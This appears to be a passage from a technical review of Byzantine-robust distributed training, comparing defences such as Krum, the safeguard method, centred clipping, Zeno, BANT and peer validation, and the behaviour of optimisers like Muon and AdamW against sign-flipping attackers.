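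The comparison is unfair to Krum in two of the three columns, where two attackers among five or six workers violate its requirement that $n>2f+2$. With five workers and $f=2$, Krum scores each update by its distance to a single nearest neighbour. The two attackers send nearly identical updates, so Krum is bound to select one of them. Only the EuroSAT column meets the requirement, and Krum scored 0.41 there.

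Benjamin and colleagues removed one part of FedSECA at a time and found that its success against reversal comes from the agreement weights. With equal weights, the CIFAR-10 score fell from 0.82 to 0.02. Removing the limits on magnitude made no difference against this reversal, but it cut the score from 0.72 to 0.03 against attackers that enlarged their gradients.

FedSECA discards useful information along with the attacks. Without attackers, it scored 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on the skin images, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for the mean. It also compares every pair of workers, so its running time grows quickly with the number of workers. For a network with 11 million parameters, one aggregation on a processor took about 5 seconds with 4 workers and more than two hours with 256, while averaging took 12 seconds with 256 workers.

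An attacker who knows the method could probably exploit the fact that the server measures agreement over all coordinates but votes only on each worker's largest entries. Attackers could copy the honest signs in the 90% of coordinates that don't count in their votes, which would earn them a high weight, and reverse the signs in the other 10%. If they all chose the same coordinates to reverse, they might outnumber the honest workers with large entries there. None of the seven attacks in the paper does this.

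## Can the server recognise attackers over time or with trusted data?

Mini-batch noise can hide a reversed gradient in a single round. A server that records each worker's messages can detect the reversal over time, because it pushes in the same direction every round while the noise mostly cancels out. A server with some trusted data can also use it to test each update, which can work even when most workers are attackers.

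### Adding up a worker's gradients

Suppose the true gradient has length $V$ and stays constant for $T$ rounds, and the noise in one honest estimate has a typical length of $r$. If the server adds up each worker's messages, the sums of two honest workers differ only by noise and lie about $\sqrt{2T}\,r$ apart. The squared distance between the sums of a blind attacker and an honest worker is about

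$$(1+c)^2\,T^2V^2+(1+c^2)\,T\,r^2 .$$

The attack's contribution to the distance grows in proportion to $T$, while the noise's contribution grows with $\sqrt T$. The table gives the distances in multiples of $V$ when the noise is five times as long as the gradient.

| Rounds added up | Two honest workers | Attacker at $c=1$ | Attacker at $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 22 | 30 | 19 |
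| 100 | 71 | 212 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 224 | 2,012 | 1,111 |

After one round, the plain flip barely stands out, and the small reversal is closer to an honest message than another honest message would be. After 100 rounds, both are easy to spot. The attack adds more to the distance than the honest spread does once the number of rounds $T$ exceeds $2r^2/\big((1+c)^2V^2\big)$. For the plain flip that takes 13 rounds here, but it would take 1,250 if the noise were 50 times as long as the gradient. Detection therefore takes longer as the model approaches a minimum, because the gradient shrinks relative to the noise.

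Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some kind of memory is necessary. Their proof covers any method whose result stays the same when each round's messages are shuffled among the workers, including the median, Krum and majority voting without momentum. For any such method, given enough workers, there is a problem with a single minimum on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount on the order of $\alpha\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\mu$ the smallest curvature.

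Memory of past rounds helps only if the attackers stay the same. If different workers could attack in each round, the same lower bound would apply to every algorithm. In *Fall of Empires*, for example, the attackers changed at random every round, so records of individual workers could not identify them.

### The safeguard method

Allen-Zhu and colleagues built a defence on these sums. For each worker $i$, the server keeps

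$$A_i=\sum_{k}\frac{\tilde g_{i,k}}{n_k},$$

where $\tilde g_{i,k}$ is the worker's message in round $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of workers still taking part. The server looks for a median worker, one whose sum lies within a threshold distance of the sums of more than half the workers. It expels any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the median worker's, and it averages the messages of the rest. The threshold grows with $\sqrt T$, as honest noise does. Attackers that stay within it can therefore shift the average by an amount per round that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

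The sums restart at regular intervals. The safeguard's main version keeps two for each worker, one restarting after every pass over the data and the other after every six. An older method for convex problems added up gradients from the start of training, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that attackers could leave their permitted deviation unused and then use it all at once. Four of ten workers could send $-5$ times their gradients for five passes without being detected. If they did so within the first 75 passes, the model's weights diverged before the end of one pass.

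In the sign-flip test, 4 of 10 workers reversed their gradients without scaling them, and each worker used mini-batches of 10. The safeguard caught all four attackers within 150 rounds, less than a third of one pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10 at round 150, the honest workers' sums were at most 6.9 from the median worker's, while an attacker's could be more than 11 away. The server set its cut-off at 1.5 times the distance from the median worker that took in a majority of workers, with a minimum of 7.5, so the cut-off at that round must have been between 7.5 and 10.4.

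The table gives the test accuracy under this attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest gradients only, no attack | 91.7% | 68.0% |
| Safeguard with two windows | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| Plain mean | 81.4% | 38.3% |
| Geometric median | 59.7% | 10.2% |
| Krum | 57.0% | 10.9% |
| Krum, only 3 attackers | 70.9% | 28.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 22.0% | 2.1% |
| Zeno (trusted data) | 22.4% | 2.6% |

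The plain mean beat both Krum and the geometric median by more than 20 points, though Allen-Zhu and colleagues remark only that the two were no better than the mean. The unscaled flip slowed the mean but was too weak to reverse it. Krum and this version of the geometric median each output a single worker's message. With mini-batches of 10, noise probably hid most of the difference between honest and reversed messages. If they chose a message completely at random, the expected update would be $0.6g-0.4g=0.2g$, the same as the mean's, but with about three times as much noise.

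Attackers can adapt by shrinking their reversals, and the reversal at a scale of 0.6 described earlier escaped the safeguard completely. Honest workers' sums are 6.9 apart and a plain flip's sum is 11 away from them, so the distance formula puts an attacker at 0.6 about 8.9 away, which may be inside the cut-off. The attacker would still drift outside it later if the gradient kept the same direction, but in practice the gradient turns as the model moves, so its sum grows more slowly than $T$. At a scale of 0.7, the two-window version of the safeguard caught one, two and four of the four attackers in its three CIFAR-10 runs.

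Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent expulsion risky. An honest worker with unusual data also drifts away from the others in proportion to $T$, so the safeguard could expel it. The method's theory covers only workers that draw data from the same distribution. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a milder version that readmits everyone when a window ends. If the server needs 150 rounds to catch readmitted attackers, they are active for 5% of a six-pass window. Accuracy stayed high in this test, although the attackers used small hidden shifts instead of reversals.

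### Momentum and clipping

Worker momentum uses past gradients without expelling any workers. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, as in Signum but with magnitudes as well as signs, and the server applies a robust rule to these averages. If the gradient changes slowly, $\beta=0.9$ divides the noise by 4.4 and $\beta=0.99$ divides it by 14. In the example where the noise is five times as long as the gradient, this reduces the distance between two honest messages from $7.1V$ to $1.6V$ and $0.5V$ respectively. A plain flip still lies at least $2V$ from the honest mean, so it becomes much easier to recognise.

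Farhadkhani and colleagues measure a rule by its resilience coefficient $\lambda$. The rule's output may differ from the honest mean by at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest messages. Minimum diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ messages whose largest pairwise distance is smallest, has $\lambda = 2f/(n-f)$, or 0.5 for $f=5$ attackers among $n=25$ workers. If honest messages are $7.1V$ apart, the error can be as large as $3.5V$, which is enough to reverse the update. At $\beta=0.99$ the limit is about $0.25V$, which is too small to reverse it.

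They prove that momentum combined with several such rules converges for any minority of attackers. In their experiments, momentum alone and the rules alone each performed poorly against some attacks, while the combination worked best. With a larger $\beta$, the running average falls further behind when the gradient changes. Momentum also cannot remove differences between workers' gradients that come from heterogeneous data.

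Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for use with momentum, limits how strongly each message can pull on the result. The server starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous round's result. It shortens each message's difference from $v$ to at most $\tau$, moves $v$ by the average of these differences, and can repeat the process until $v$ settles. The final result satisfies

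$$\sum_{i=1}^n (v_i-v)\,\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert v_i-v\rVert}\Big)=0 ,$$

where $v_i$ is worker $i$'s message. If all honest workers send $g$ and the attackers send enormous reversals, the two sides balance at a distance of $f\tau/(n-f)$ from $g$, whatever the scale. For 5 attackers among 25 workers, this is a quarter of $\tau$.

A very small $\tau$ makes the rule behave like the geometric median, and a very large one makes it behave like the mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that choosing $\tau$ requires knowing the noise variance. They also point out that the convergence proof covers only attacker fractions below 1/9.7, or about 10%.

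### Checking other workers' calculations

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) pairs centred clipping with random checks. Its system has no central server, so each worker combines one slice of the gradient for everyone else. Clipping limits the damage in each round, and the checks gradually remove the attackers.

All peers can access the training data, and a public random seed determines each peer's mini-batch. In each round, every peer broadcasts a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits it to what it computed. A joint random draw, which attackers can neither predict nor influence, then selects a validator and a peer to check. The validator recalculates that peer's gradient and compares the hashes. If it reports a mismatch, all the peers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused peer if its gradient was wrong, or the validator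 if the accusation was false.

The validator uses the same mini-batch, so noise does not affect the check, and a reversal fails whether its scale is 0.001 or 1,000. With one check per round and 7 attackers among 16 peers, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker in a given round is $\tfrac{9}{16}\times\tfrac1{15}$, or about 1 in 27. An attacker that cheats in only one round out of ten can expect to last ten times as long as one that cheats every round, but to send the same number of bad gradients.

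Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these 16 peers. The 7 attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then sent $-1000$ times their own gradients. A scale of 1.3 would have stalled a plain average. Checking message lengths would have exposed the attack immediately, but the researchers left that check out to test the clipping.

In all the attacks tested, the peers usually banned every attacker within 150 steps. With strong clipping ($\tau=1$), one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from the sign flip. Weak clipping ($\tau=10$) was most vulnerable to attacks with large messages. This fits the formula, under which 7 attackers can shift each slice by $0.78\,\tau$. Attacking only every tenth step made the attack last longer but reduced its peak effect.

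They also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, in a single run on 64 machines, 31 of them hostile, with four validators. When the attackers began flipping signs at step 5,000, the training loss rose for about 20 steps. The system banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150.

With two validators among 16 peers, the checks use an eighth of the total computing time. They also cannot work with private data, and they require honest machines to produce results that are identical down to the last bit, which different types of processor may not do. If outsiders can join, a banned attacker may return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period, in which newcomers' gradients are checked but do not affect the model, so an attacker can return only after doing a lot of honest work.

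### Scoring updates on trusted data

Zeno, an earlier method from the group behind Zeno++, gives the server a small trusted sample. The server calculates how much each worker's message $u$ would reduce the loss $f_s$ on that sample:

$$\text{score}(u)=f_s(x)-f_s(x-\eta u)-\rho\,\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises long messages. The server discards the $b$ messages with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The method does not compare workers with a majority, so it can in principle withstand any number of attackers up to $b$.

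In the safeguard experiments, Zeno failed against the plain flip. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had given it only 10 examples per round, and they argue that this is too few to show whether a gradient points the right way. A test with outdated gradients supports their argument, because Zeno accepted 58% of the honest gradients and random selection would have accepted 60%. But random selection would also have kept 20% of the gradient on average, like the plain mean, so near-random selection doesn't fully explain why Zeno finished at 22% accuracy and the mean at 81%.

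Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 against attackers that sent $-10$ times their gradients. With 4 attackers among 10 workers, Zeno++ trained the model only slightly more slowly than asynchronous SGD did without attackers. With 8 attackers, training was slower but still made reasonable progress.

The larger scale does not explain the success, because Zeno++ first rescales every message to the length of the server's own gradient $v$, computed on trusted data. It then accepts a message if

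$$\cos\theta\ge\frac{\rho}{\eta}-\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the message and $v$, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The scale $c$ cancels out. In the original Zeno, a large scale would even make attackers easier to catch, because it increases the penalty on length.

Sample size is a more likely explanation. Each score depends roughly on the inner product of the worker's and the server's noisy gradients. When noise dominates both gradients, the score's signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the product of the two sample sizes. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used 10 examples on each side and Xie and colleagues used 128, so the ratio would be 12.8 times as large for Xie and colleagues if everything else were equal. The networks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

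Zeno++ also accepts any message that meets a fixed standard, whereas Zeno always accepts the same number of messages. The standard rejected about half of the honest gradients. With 8 attackers among 10 workers, roughly one message in ten would then be both honest and accepted, which helps explain the slower training. The server drew its samples from 2,500 images it had set aside. Training on those images alone worked badly, so the workers' gradients were still useful.

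The test loosens near a minimum. With the paper's settings, the cosine must be at least $0.02-0.1/\lVert v\rVert^2$. Once $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, this limit falls below $-1$, so every message passes, even an exact reversal. The rescaling keeps these messages short, but a majority of attackers could use them to stop the model from settling.

### BANT and hostile majorities

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine a test on trusted data with a memory of each worker's past results. Their method, BANT, measures how much worker $i$'s message would reduce the loss on the server's trial data, and calls this reduction $\theta_i$. It then updates the worker's trust score:

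$$w_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,w_i+\beta\,\frac{\max(\theta_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\theta_j,0)} .$$

The server sums the messages, weighted by these scores, but leaves out any message that would increase the trial loss in the current round. It can therefore reject a suddenly reversed gradient even from a worker with a good record.

Suppose ten workers start with scores of 0.1, six of them reverse their gradients, and $\beta=0.5$. If the test identifies all six and the honest workers do equally well, each honest score rises to 0.175. The four honest messages then produce a step 70% as long as normal, and 85% as long in the next round.

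Two variants use the trial data differently. AutoBANT searches for the combination of weights that most reduces the trial loss. SimBANT scores each worker by how closely its updated model's predictions match a reference, such as the server's own model or the correct labels.

Molodtsov and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 10 workers and 500 trial images. The attackers reversed their updates without scaling them.

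| Method | No attack | 4 of 10 attack | 6 of 10 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with Adam | 90.2% | 62.4% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping | 91.7% | 51.1% | 10.2% |
| Safeguard | 91.8% | 82.6% | 10.0% |
| Zeno | 91.0% | 83.8% | 41.0% |
| BANT | 86.4% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| AutoBANT | 90.6% | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| SimBANT | 90.9% | 85.2% | 82.7% |

BANT and its variants were the only methods that still worked well with six attackers. The safeguard and centred clipping rely on an honest majority, so neither could be expected to work. The safeguard's median worker would probably be an attacker here, so the server would expel the honest workers. Zeno was set to discard only three messages. Even with perfect scores, it would have averaged four honest messages with three reversed ones, leaving 14% of the gradient.

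With four attackers, BANT's lead was small, and with no attack it was less accurate than the others. The comparison may also be unfair to the safeguard. Each worker made a full pass over its data before reporting, so the safeguard probably had only one message per worker to add up in its one-pass window and six in its six-pass window.

BANT did worse than plain averaging against a small reversal, in which half the workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.5. Plain averaging kept 25% of the gradient and reached 83.2% accuracy, while BANT reached 75.1%, SimBANT 82.7% and AutoBANT 84.7%.

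Unlike Zeno, BANT doesn't need to know the number of attackers. Molodtsov and colleagues tested both on heart recordings from five hospitals, three of which sent random gradients. Zeno's F1 score depended on how many messages it discarded. It was 0.09 with two, 0.77 with three and 0.70 with four, while BANT scored 0.81.

BANT's convergence theorem requires only one honest worker, and the server can fill that role. Its error bound has one term that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ trial examples and another that depends on how much the workers' data differ. In the experiments, BANT and SimBANT remained stable with as few as 100 trial images, but AutoBANT broke down at that number. When the workers held very different mixtures of classes, BANT's accuracy fluctuated widely under other attacks, while its two variants stayed steady.

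Attackers that know the trial data could get around these tests. They could take the reversed gradient, remove the part that affects the trial loss, and add a small step that lowers that loss. If the cosine between the trial gradient and the true gradient is 0.5, the resulting vector can oppose the true gradient with almost 87% of the strength of a full reversal of the same length. Zeno++ would limit the vector's length, but BANT doesn't rescale messages, so a larger scale could increase both the attacker's trust score and the damage until the step became so long that the trial loss rose.

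None of these papers tests such an attack. Keeping the trial data secret would make it harder, as would regularly drawing a new sample, which Zeno++ does. The hospital experiment took its 100 trial recordings from a public dataset, which an attacker could also download.

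## Does the optimiser's step rule matter under robust aggregation?

In every round, the server combines the workers' messages into one vector $u$, and the step rule converts $u$ into a parameter update. The defences described so far mostly concern how the messages are combined. The step rule cannot correct a reversed $u$, because every rule discussed here takes opposite steps for $u$ and $-u$. But it affects how much the model learns when $u$ is too short or only partly wrong, and how far the model moves when $u$ points uphill.

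### From a combined vector to a step

Plain SGD changes the parameters by $-\eta u$, so a longer $u$ gives a longer step. Normalised SGD, sign updates and Muon instead fix the size of the step in advance and choose the direction that makes the most progress against $u$:

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\lVert d\rVert\le\eta}\ \langle u,d\rangle .$$

This is steepest descent. Which direction is steepest depends on the norm, the measure of a step's size:

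| Step rule | Measure of size | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised SGD | Euclidean length | $-\eta\,u/\lVert u\rVert_2$ |
| Sign update | Largest entry | $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$ |
| Muon | Largest singular value of each weight matrix | $-\eta\,UV^\top$ |

In the last row, $UV^\top$ is the polar factor of the combined matrix, whose singular value decomposition is $u=U\Sigma V^\top$. Implementations of Muon only approximate $UV^\top$, using a few rounds of matrix multiplication, because an exact decomposition is slow. *Beyond the Ideal* (Shulgin, AlRashed and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much this approximation degrades performance. Muon is appealing because language models trained with it learn more from the same amount of text than those trained with AdamW, according to *MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2025).

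AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With common settings they are

$$a\leftarrow 0.9\,a+0.1\,u,\qquad b\leftarrow 0.999\,b+0.001\,u^2,$$

and the step is $-\eta\,a/(\sqrt b+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If $u$ stays the same for long enough, $a/\sqrt b$ approaches $\mathrm{sign}(u)$, so AdamW then behaves like a sign update.

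Like Global Lion, AdamW is sensitive to a single extreme value because of its memory. Suppose $u$ has been 1 in some coordinate for a long time and is then −1000 for one round. The average $a$ stays negative for 44 rounds, and the hostile value moves the parameter about 30 normal steps in the wrong direction. The average $b$ jumps to about 1,000, so honest steps shrink to a thirtieth of their usual size and take thousands of rounds to recover. A robust aggregation rule prevents this by keeping such values out of $u$.

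A robust rule's output can still be partly wrong. Take two possible gradients for a small weight matrix,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows how much a small step reduces the loss, as a percentage of the reduction the same rule would achieve with the correct gradient. A negative figure means the loss rises.

| Combined matrix | SGD | Normalised SGD | Sign | Muon |
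|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6\,G$ | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $-0.2\,G$ | −20% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| $G$ with the 1 changed to −0.1 | 94% | 96% | 60% | 60% |
| $G$ with the 4 changed to −4 | −88% | −88% | −60% | −60% |
| $H$ with one entry changed to −0.1 | 73% | 84% | 50% | 88% |

The three rules with a fixed step size are unaffected if the aggregate shrinks, but they turn a slight reversal into a full step uphill. Sign updates and Muon give a weak direction as much weight as a strong one, so a small error in a weak direction harms them more than it harms SGD, while a reversal of the strongest direction harms them less. When many entries belong to the same singular direction, as in $H$, one wrong entry affects Muon's step less than it affects a sign update.

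Malinovsky and colleagues give a general bound for all three fixed-size rules. If $g$ is the true gradient and $L$ limits the loss's curvature, then

$$F(x_{t+1})\le F(x_t)-\eta\lVert g\rVert_*+2\eta\lVert g-u\rVert_*+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the Euclidean length for normalised SGD, the sum of absolute entries for sign updates and the sum of singular values for Muon. If the error in $u$ is less than half the size of the gradient in this norm, a small enough step always lowers the loss. In the third row of the table, Muon's gradient has size 5 and the error 1.1, so the bound guarantees progress of at least $5 - 2 \times 1.1 = 2.8$. The actual progress is 3.

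### Four step rules on the same kind of messages

Malinovsky and colleagues compared the step rules on CIFAR-10 with 5 attackers among 25 workers. They trained ResNet-18 with very different mixtures of classes on different workers. Honest workers sent momentum with $\beta=0.9$, and the server bucketed the messages in pairs before combining them with a geometric median. Only the step rule and its learning rate changed.

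The table gives average accuracy across the ten classes after at most 500 rounds, as a mean of five runs.

| Step rule | No attack | Sign flip, $c=1$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.8% | 29.2% | 10.6 |
| Normalised SGD | 49.0% | 34.8% | 14.2 |
| Sign update | 54.3% | 41.6% | 12.7 |
| Muon | 88.0% | 78.4% | 9.6 |

Muon was 37 points ahead of the sign update under the attack, but it was already 34 points ahead without it. Most of its advantage therefore comes from faster learning. Muon also lost the fewest points, but the differences in this column are only a few points, about as large as the variation between runs.

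A different attack, which shifted every coordinate of the honest mean against its sign by 0.45 standard deviations, changed how the optimisers ranked by points lost. Muon fell 14.0 points to 74.0%, and the sign update fell 13.0 points to 41.3%.

Both comparisons have a flaw. The runs without an attack divided the training data among 25 honest workers and the attacked runs among 20, so the attack was not the only difference. The short training runs also favour a fast optimiser. SGD was far from finished at 40%, and the momentum setting didn't suit it. With a shorter running average ($\beta=0.7$), it reached 50.6% without an attack. The same change barely helped Muon without an attack, but raised it from 74.0% to 82.7% under the shifting attack.

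On three other image datasets, Muon had the highest accuracy and the smallest drop in accuracy under the sign flip. Its accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MNIST, 2.2 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.2 on CIFAR-100, while SGD's fell by between 12 and 21 points. However, the learning rates came from the CIFAR-10 experiments and might have suited SGD badly on the new tasks.

Average accuracy across classes can also hide a serious failure on one class. With Muon on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy fell from 72% without an attack to 26% under the sign flip, and varied greatly between runs. With SGD, it fell from 4% to zero.

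### The cost of the robust rule

The plain mean matched or beat the geometric median in every mild test where Malinovsky and colleagues ran both, and the attacks in those tests were too weak to reverse the mean's direction. Bucketing shifts the threshold of 4 only slightly. Pairing 25 messages leaves one unpaired, which counts twice as much as each of the others when the server averages the groups. The threshold becomes 3.3 if an attacker sent the unpaired message and 4.2 otherwise, both still well above the scales used.

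Results for other aggregation rules show how much the choice matters. All figures below are accuracies under the sign flip at $c=1$, with messages bucketed in pairs.

| Aggregation rule | SGD | Normalised SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39.3% | 46.3% | 88.3% |
| Geometric median | 29.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% |
| Centred clipping | 16.8% | 25.2% | 69.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 11.3% | 13.2% | 28.0% |
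| Krum | 14.1% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

Under the attack, Muon lost 0.9 points with the mean and 9.6 with the geometric median. Most of the damage in the step-rule comparison therefore came from how the geometric median responded to the attack. Malinovsky and colleagues likewise attribute the gaps under these mild reversals largely to the robust aggregation rule.

Muon was the best of the three step rules with every aggregation rule, but it couldn't make up for a poor aggregation rule. With Krum or the coordinate-wise median, it did worse than normalised SGD did with a plain mean. Krum hurt performance even without an attack, when Muon reached only 55%.

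The mean loses its advantage once attackers can reverse it. In the experiment where attackers chose the most damaging of four messages each round, Muon's accuracy fell to 10.0% with a plain mean. The geometric median clearly helped, but accuracy still fell from 88.1% to 36.5%.

### Reversals above the threshold

Malinovsky and colleagues also tested a reversal at $c=5$, which is strong enough to flip the direction of the plain average. Every run used the same 20 honest workers with the same data. In the runs without an attack, copies of the honest mean replaced the five attack messages.

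On ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 5.4 million parameters, the comparison with AdamW went as follows:

| Step rule | No attack | Sign flip, $c=5$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 64.7% | 21.5% | 43.2 |
| Muon | 66.5% | 31.7% | 34.8 |

Muon lost 8.4 points less than AdamW under attack (95% interval 4.9 to 12.0). The two optimisers performed similarly without an attack, so this is better evidence of a difference in sensitivity than the main comparison. On ResNet-18, AdamW reached 66.7% without an attack and Muon 88.1%, which is too large a gap for the same comparison.

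The step rule may not explain the difference between Muon and AdamW on ViT-Tiny. With Muon, the workers averaged their gradients over time before sending them, whereas with AdamW they sent their current gradients and only the server averaged over time. The geometric median therefore combined noisier messages under AdamW, which lets attackers shift its output further, and AdamW could not remove that error afterwards. A fairer test would give AdamW the same worker momentum.

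A further experiment compared the two step rules using the same form of message and the same starting model. Malinovsky and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with Muon for 500 rounds without an attack, then continued for 200 rounds with either Muon or tensor-wise normalisation. Tensor-wise normalisation divides each weight matrix's update by its Euclidean length and rescales it to the length an ideal Muon step would have. This preserves the relative strengths of the singular directions, which Muon makes equal.

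| Step rule for the last 200 rounds | No attack | Sign flip, $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor-wise normalisation | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| Muon | 91.4% | 85.0% |

Over ten runs, Muon lost 1.9 points less to the attack, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.3. This is the clearest evidence that Muon's step itself matters under a sign flip, but the effect is small. Under a strong version of the shifting attack, the difference was 0.8 points and could be due to chance.

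Both rules lost far less here than Muon did on ViT-Tiny. The attack began after the model had learned the task, lasted only 200 rounds and acted through small steps, as Muon's learning rate was a tenth of the one used for training from scratch. Results from an attack late in training are therefore weak evidence about the effects of one that runs from the first round.

### How strong is the guarantee?

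Malinovsky and colleagues prove that Muon with a robust aggregation rule drives the gradient down to a certain level, which depends on how much the honest workers disagree. Suppose their gradients differ from the average gradient $g$ by at most $B\lVert g\rVert_*+\zeta$ on average. Suppose also that the aggregation error is at most $s$ times the average distance between two honest messages. Apart from terms for noise and step size, the average gradient over a long run is then at most

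$$\frac{4s\zeta}{1-4sB},$$

provided that $4sB<1$.

The theorem covers a geometric median that measures distance by the sum of singular values. With 20% attackers, this rule has $s=8/3$, so $B$ must be below 0.094. Even if $B$ is zero, the guarantee allows a gradient 10.7 times as large as $\zeta$. An untrained model might already meet that bound when workers hold very different data. This value of $s$ does not apply to the experiments, which used an ordinary Euclidean geometric median.

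The theorem also covers approximate Muon steps, but an approximation error $e$ reduces the denominator to $1-e-4sB$. At $B=0$, an error of 0.3 would raise the limit from $10.7\,\zeta$ to $15.2\,\zeta$. Malinovsky and colleagues used five rounds of the approximation and note that five rounds alone do not ensure a small error.

The experiments show the expected effect of heterogeneity. When 8 of the 25 workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.1, Muon reached 69.1% on the strongly heterogeneous data, 86.9% when the workers' class mixtures were more alike, and 90.1% when they were nearly the same. Eight attackers can contaminate 8 of the 13 groups, so most of the geometric median's inputs may have been contaminated in some rounds.

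### Normalisation and double momentum

Byz-NSGDM, the method of Bolatov and colleagues, is normalised SGD with worker momentum and a robust aggregation rule. They presented it at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in March 2026. It addresses losses whose curvature grows with the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla^2F(x)\rVert\le L_0+L_1\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert .$$

On such a loss, plain SGD takes its longest steps where the surface curves most, so it can overshoot. A fixed step length prevents this. Bolatov and colleagues prove that, over $K$ rounds, the smallest gradient shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$ until it reaches a level set by the aggregation rule and the differences between workers. They also observe that replacing Euclidean length with Muon's measure of size would give a Byzantine-robust Muon, which Malinovsky and colleagues later studied.

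In an experiment on MNIST, 3 of 20 workers sent plain sign flips. The images were sorted by digit so that each worker held few classes, and every method applied nearest-neighbour mixing before the aggregation rule. Byz-NSGDM reached about 86% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for momentum SGD with the same type of decaying learning rate and 77% to 79% with a constant rate.

The four-point gap to SGD with a decaying rate is the best measure of what normalisation added. SGD's steps shrink both because the rate decays and because the gradient gets shorter. By round 100 the rate is a tenth of its initial value, so if the gradient has also shrunk tenfold, SGD's step is a hundredth of its original length, while the normalised step is a tenth. This slower shrinkage would help even without attackers, and the reported results cover only attacked runs, so they can't separate better optimisation from better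 resistance. The attack was also far too weak to reverse a plain average.

All the methods did about equally well on MNIST under the delayed reversal that Bolatov and colleagues call "Mimic". Normalisation did help on an artificial loss, $\lVert x\rVert^4$, which fits the theory closely. There, Byz-NSGDM's final gradient norm was about half that of SGD with a constant learning rate, and several times smaller than that of SGD with a decaying rate.

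*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines normalised updates with clipping to handle heavy-tailed noise, which makes extreme gradient estimates common.

Byz-DM21, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, keeps the plain SGD step and improves the messages instead. Each honest worker smooths its gradient twice:

$$v_i\leftarrow(1-\eta_m)v_i+\eta_m\tilde g_i,\qquad w_i\leftarrow(1-\eta_m)w_i+\eta_m v_i .$$

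Each worker then sends a compressed correction for the server's copy of $w_i$, and the server applies a robust rule to the updated copies. Li and colleagues prove that, for a small $\eta_m$, the second average roughly halves the noise variance that remains after the first.

Ordinary momentum can provide some of this gain. At $\eta_m=0.1$, single smoothing divides the noise by 4.4 and double smoothing divides it by 6.2, but double smoothing also raises the average age of the gradients from 9 rounds to 18. A single running average with the same delay would divide the noise by 6.1. The advantage of double momentum therefore more likely comes from its interaction with compression, where it has a better convergence bound than an earlier method with single momentum.

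Li and colleagues tested sign flips by 8 of 20 workers, using logistic regression on a9a, a binary classification dataset. Byz-DM21 and a version with extra variance reduction converged quickly and outperformed three earlier methods that also compress messages. The sign flip came from Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and without scaling it would shrink a plain average to 20% of the gradient. The methods also all differ in how they estimate gradients, so the comparison offers no evidence about the step rule.

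### Language models

Malinovsky and colleagues trained a language model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Training ran for 1,200 rounds with seven honest workers and two attackers, and the server combined their messages with a geometric median without bucketing. Two attackers among nine workers can reverse a plain average at any scale above 3.5, so a flip at $c=5$ was strong enough to test the geometric median. The table gives perplexity per byte of text, where 1.9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.9 equally likely bytes.

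| Step rule | No attack | Sign flip, $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.038 | 8.035 |
| Normalised SGD | 3.620 | 3.599 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.315 |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.876 |

The attack badly slowed SGD but had almost no effect on normalised SGD or Muon. It may have shortened the combined vector but kept its direction roughly right, which would explain the difference. Two attackers with a large scale can pull the geometric median of nine messages back by about 0.3 times the typical distance of an honest message from the honest mean. If that distance is twice the length of the gradient, 40% of the gradient remains. SGD then takes a step 40% as long as normal, while normalised SGD and Muon take full steps. SGD might have done better with a higher learning rate, since the chosen rate was the largest that Malinovsky and colleagues tried.

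Muon had lost 35 points on ViT-Tiny at the same scale. The language-model workers received portions of the same stream of stories, so their gradients probably agreed much more than those of the image workers, which had different classes. Under the strong shifting attack, Muon's perplexity rose to 1.938 and AdamW's to 2.358. Muon's perplexity was still lower, but the attack raised the two models' losses by similar amounts.

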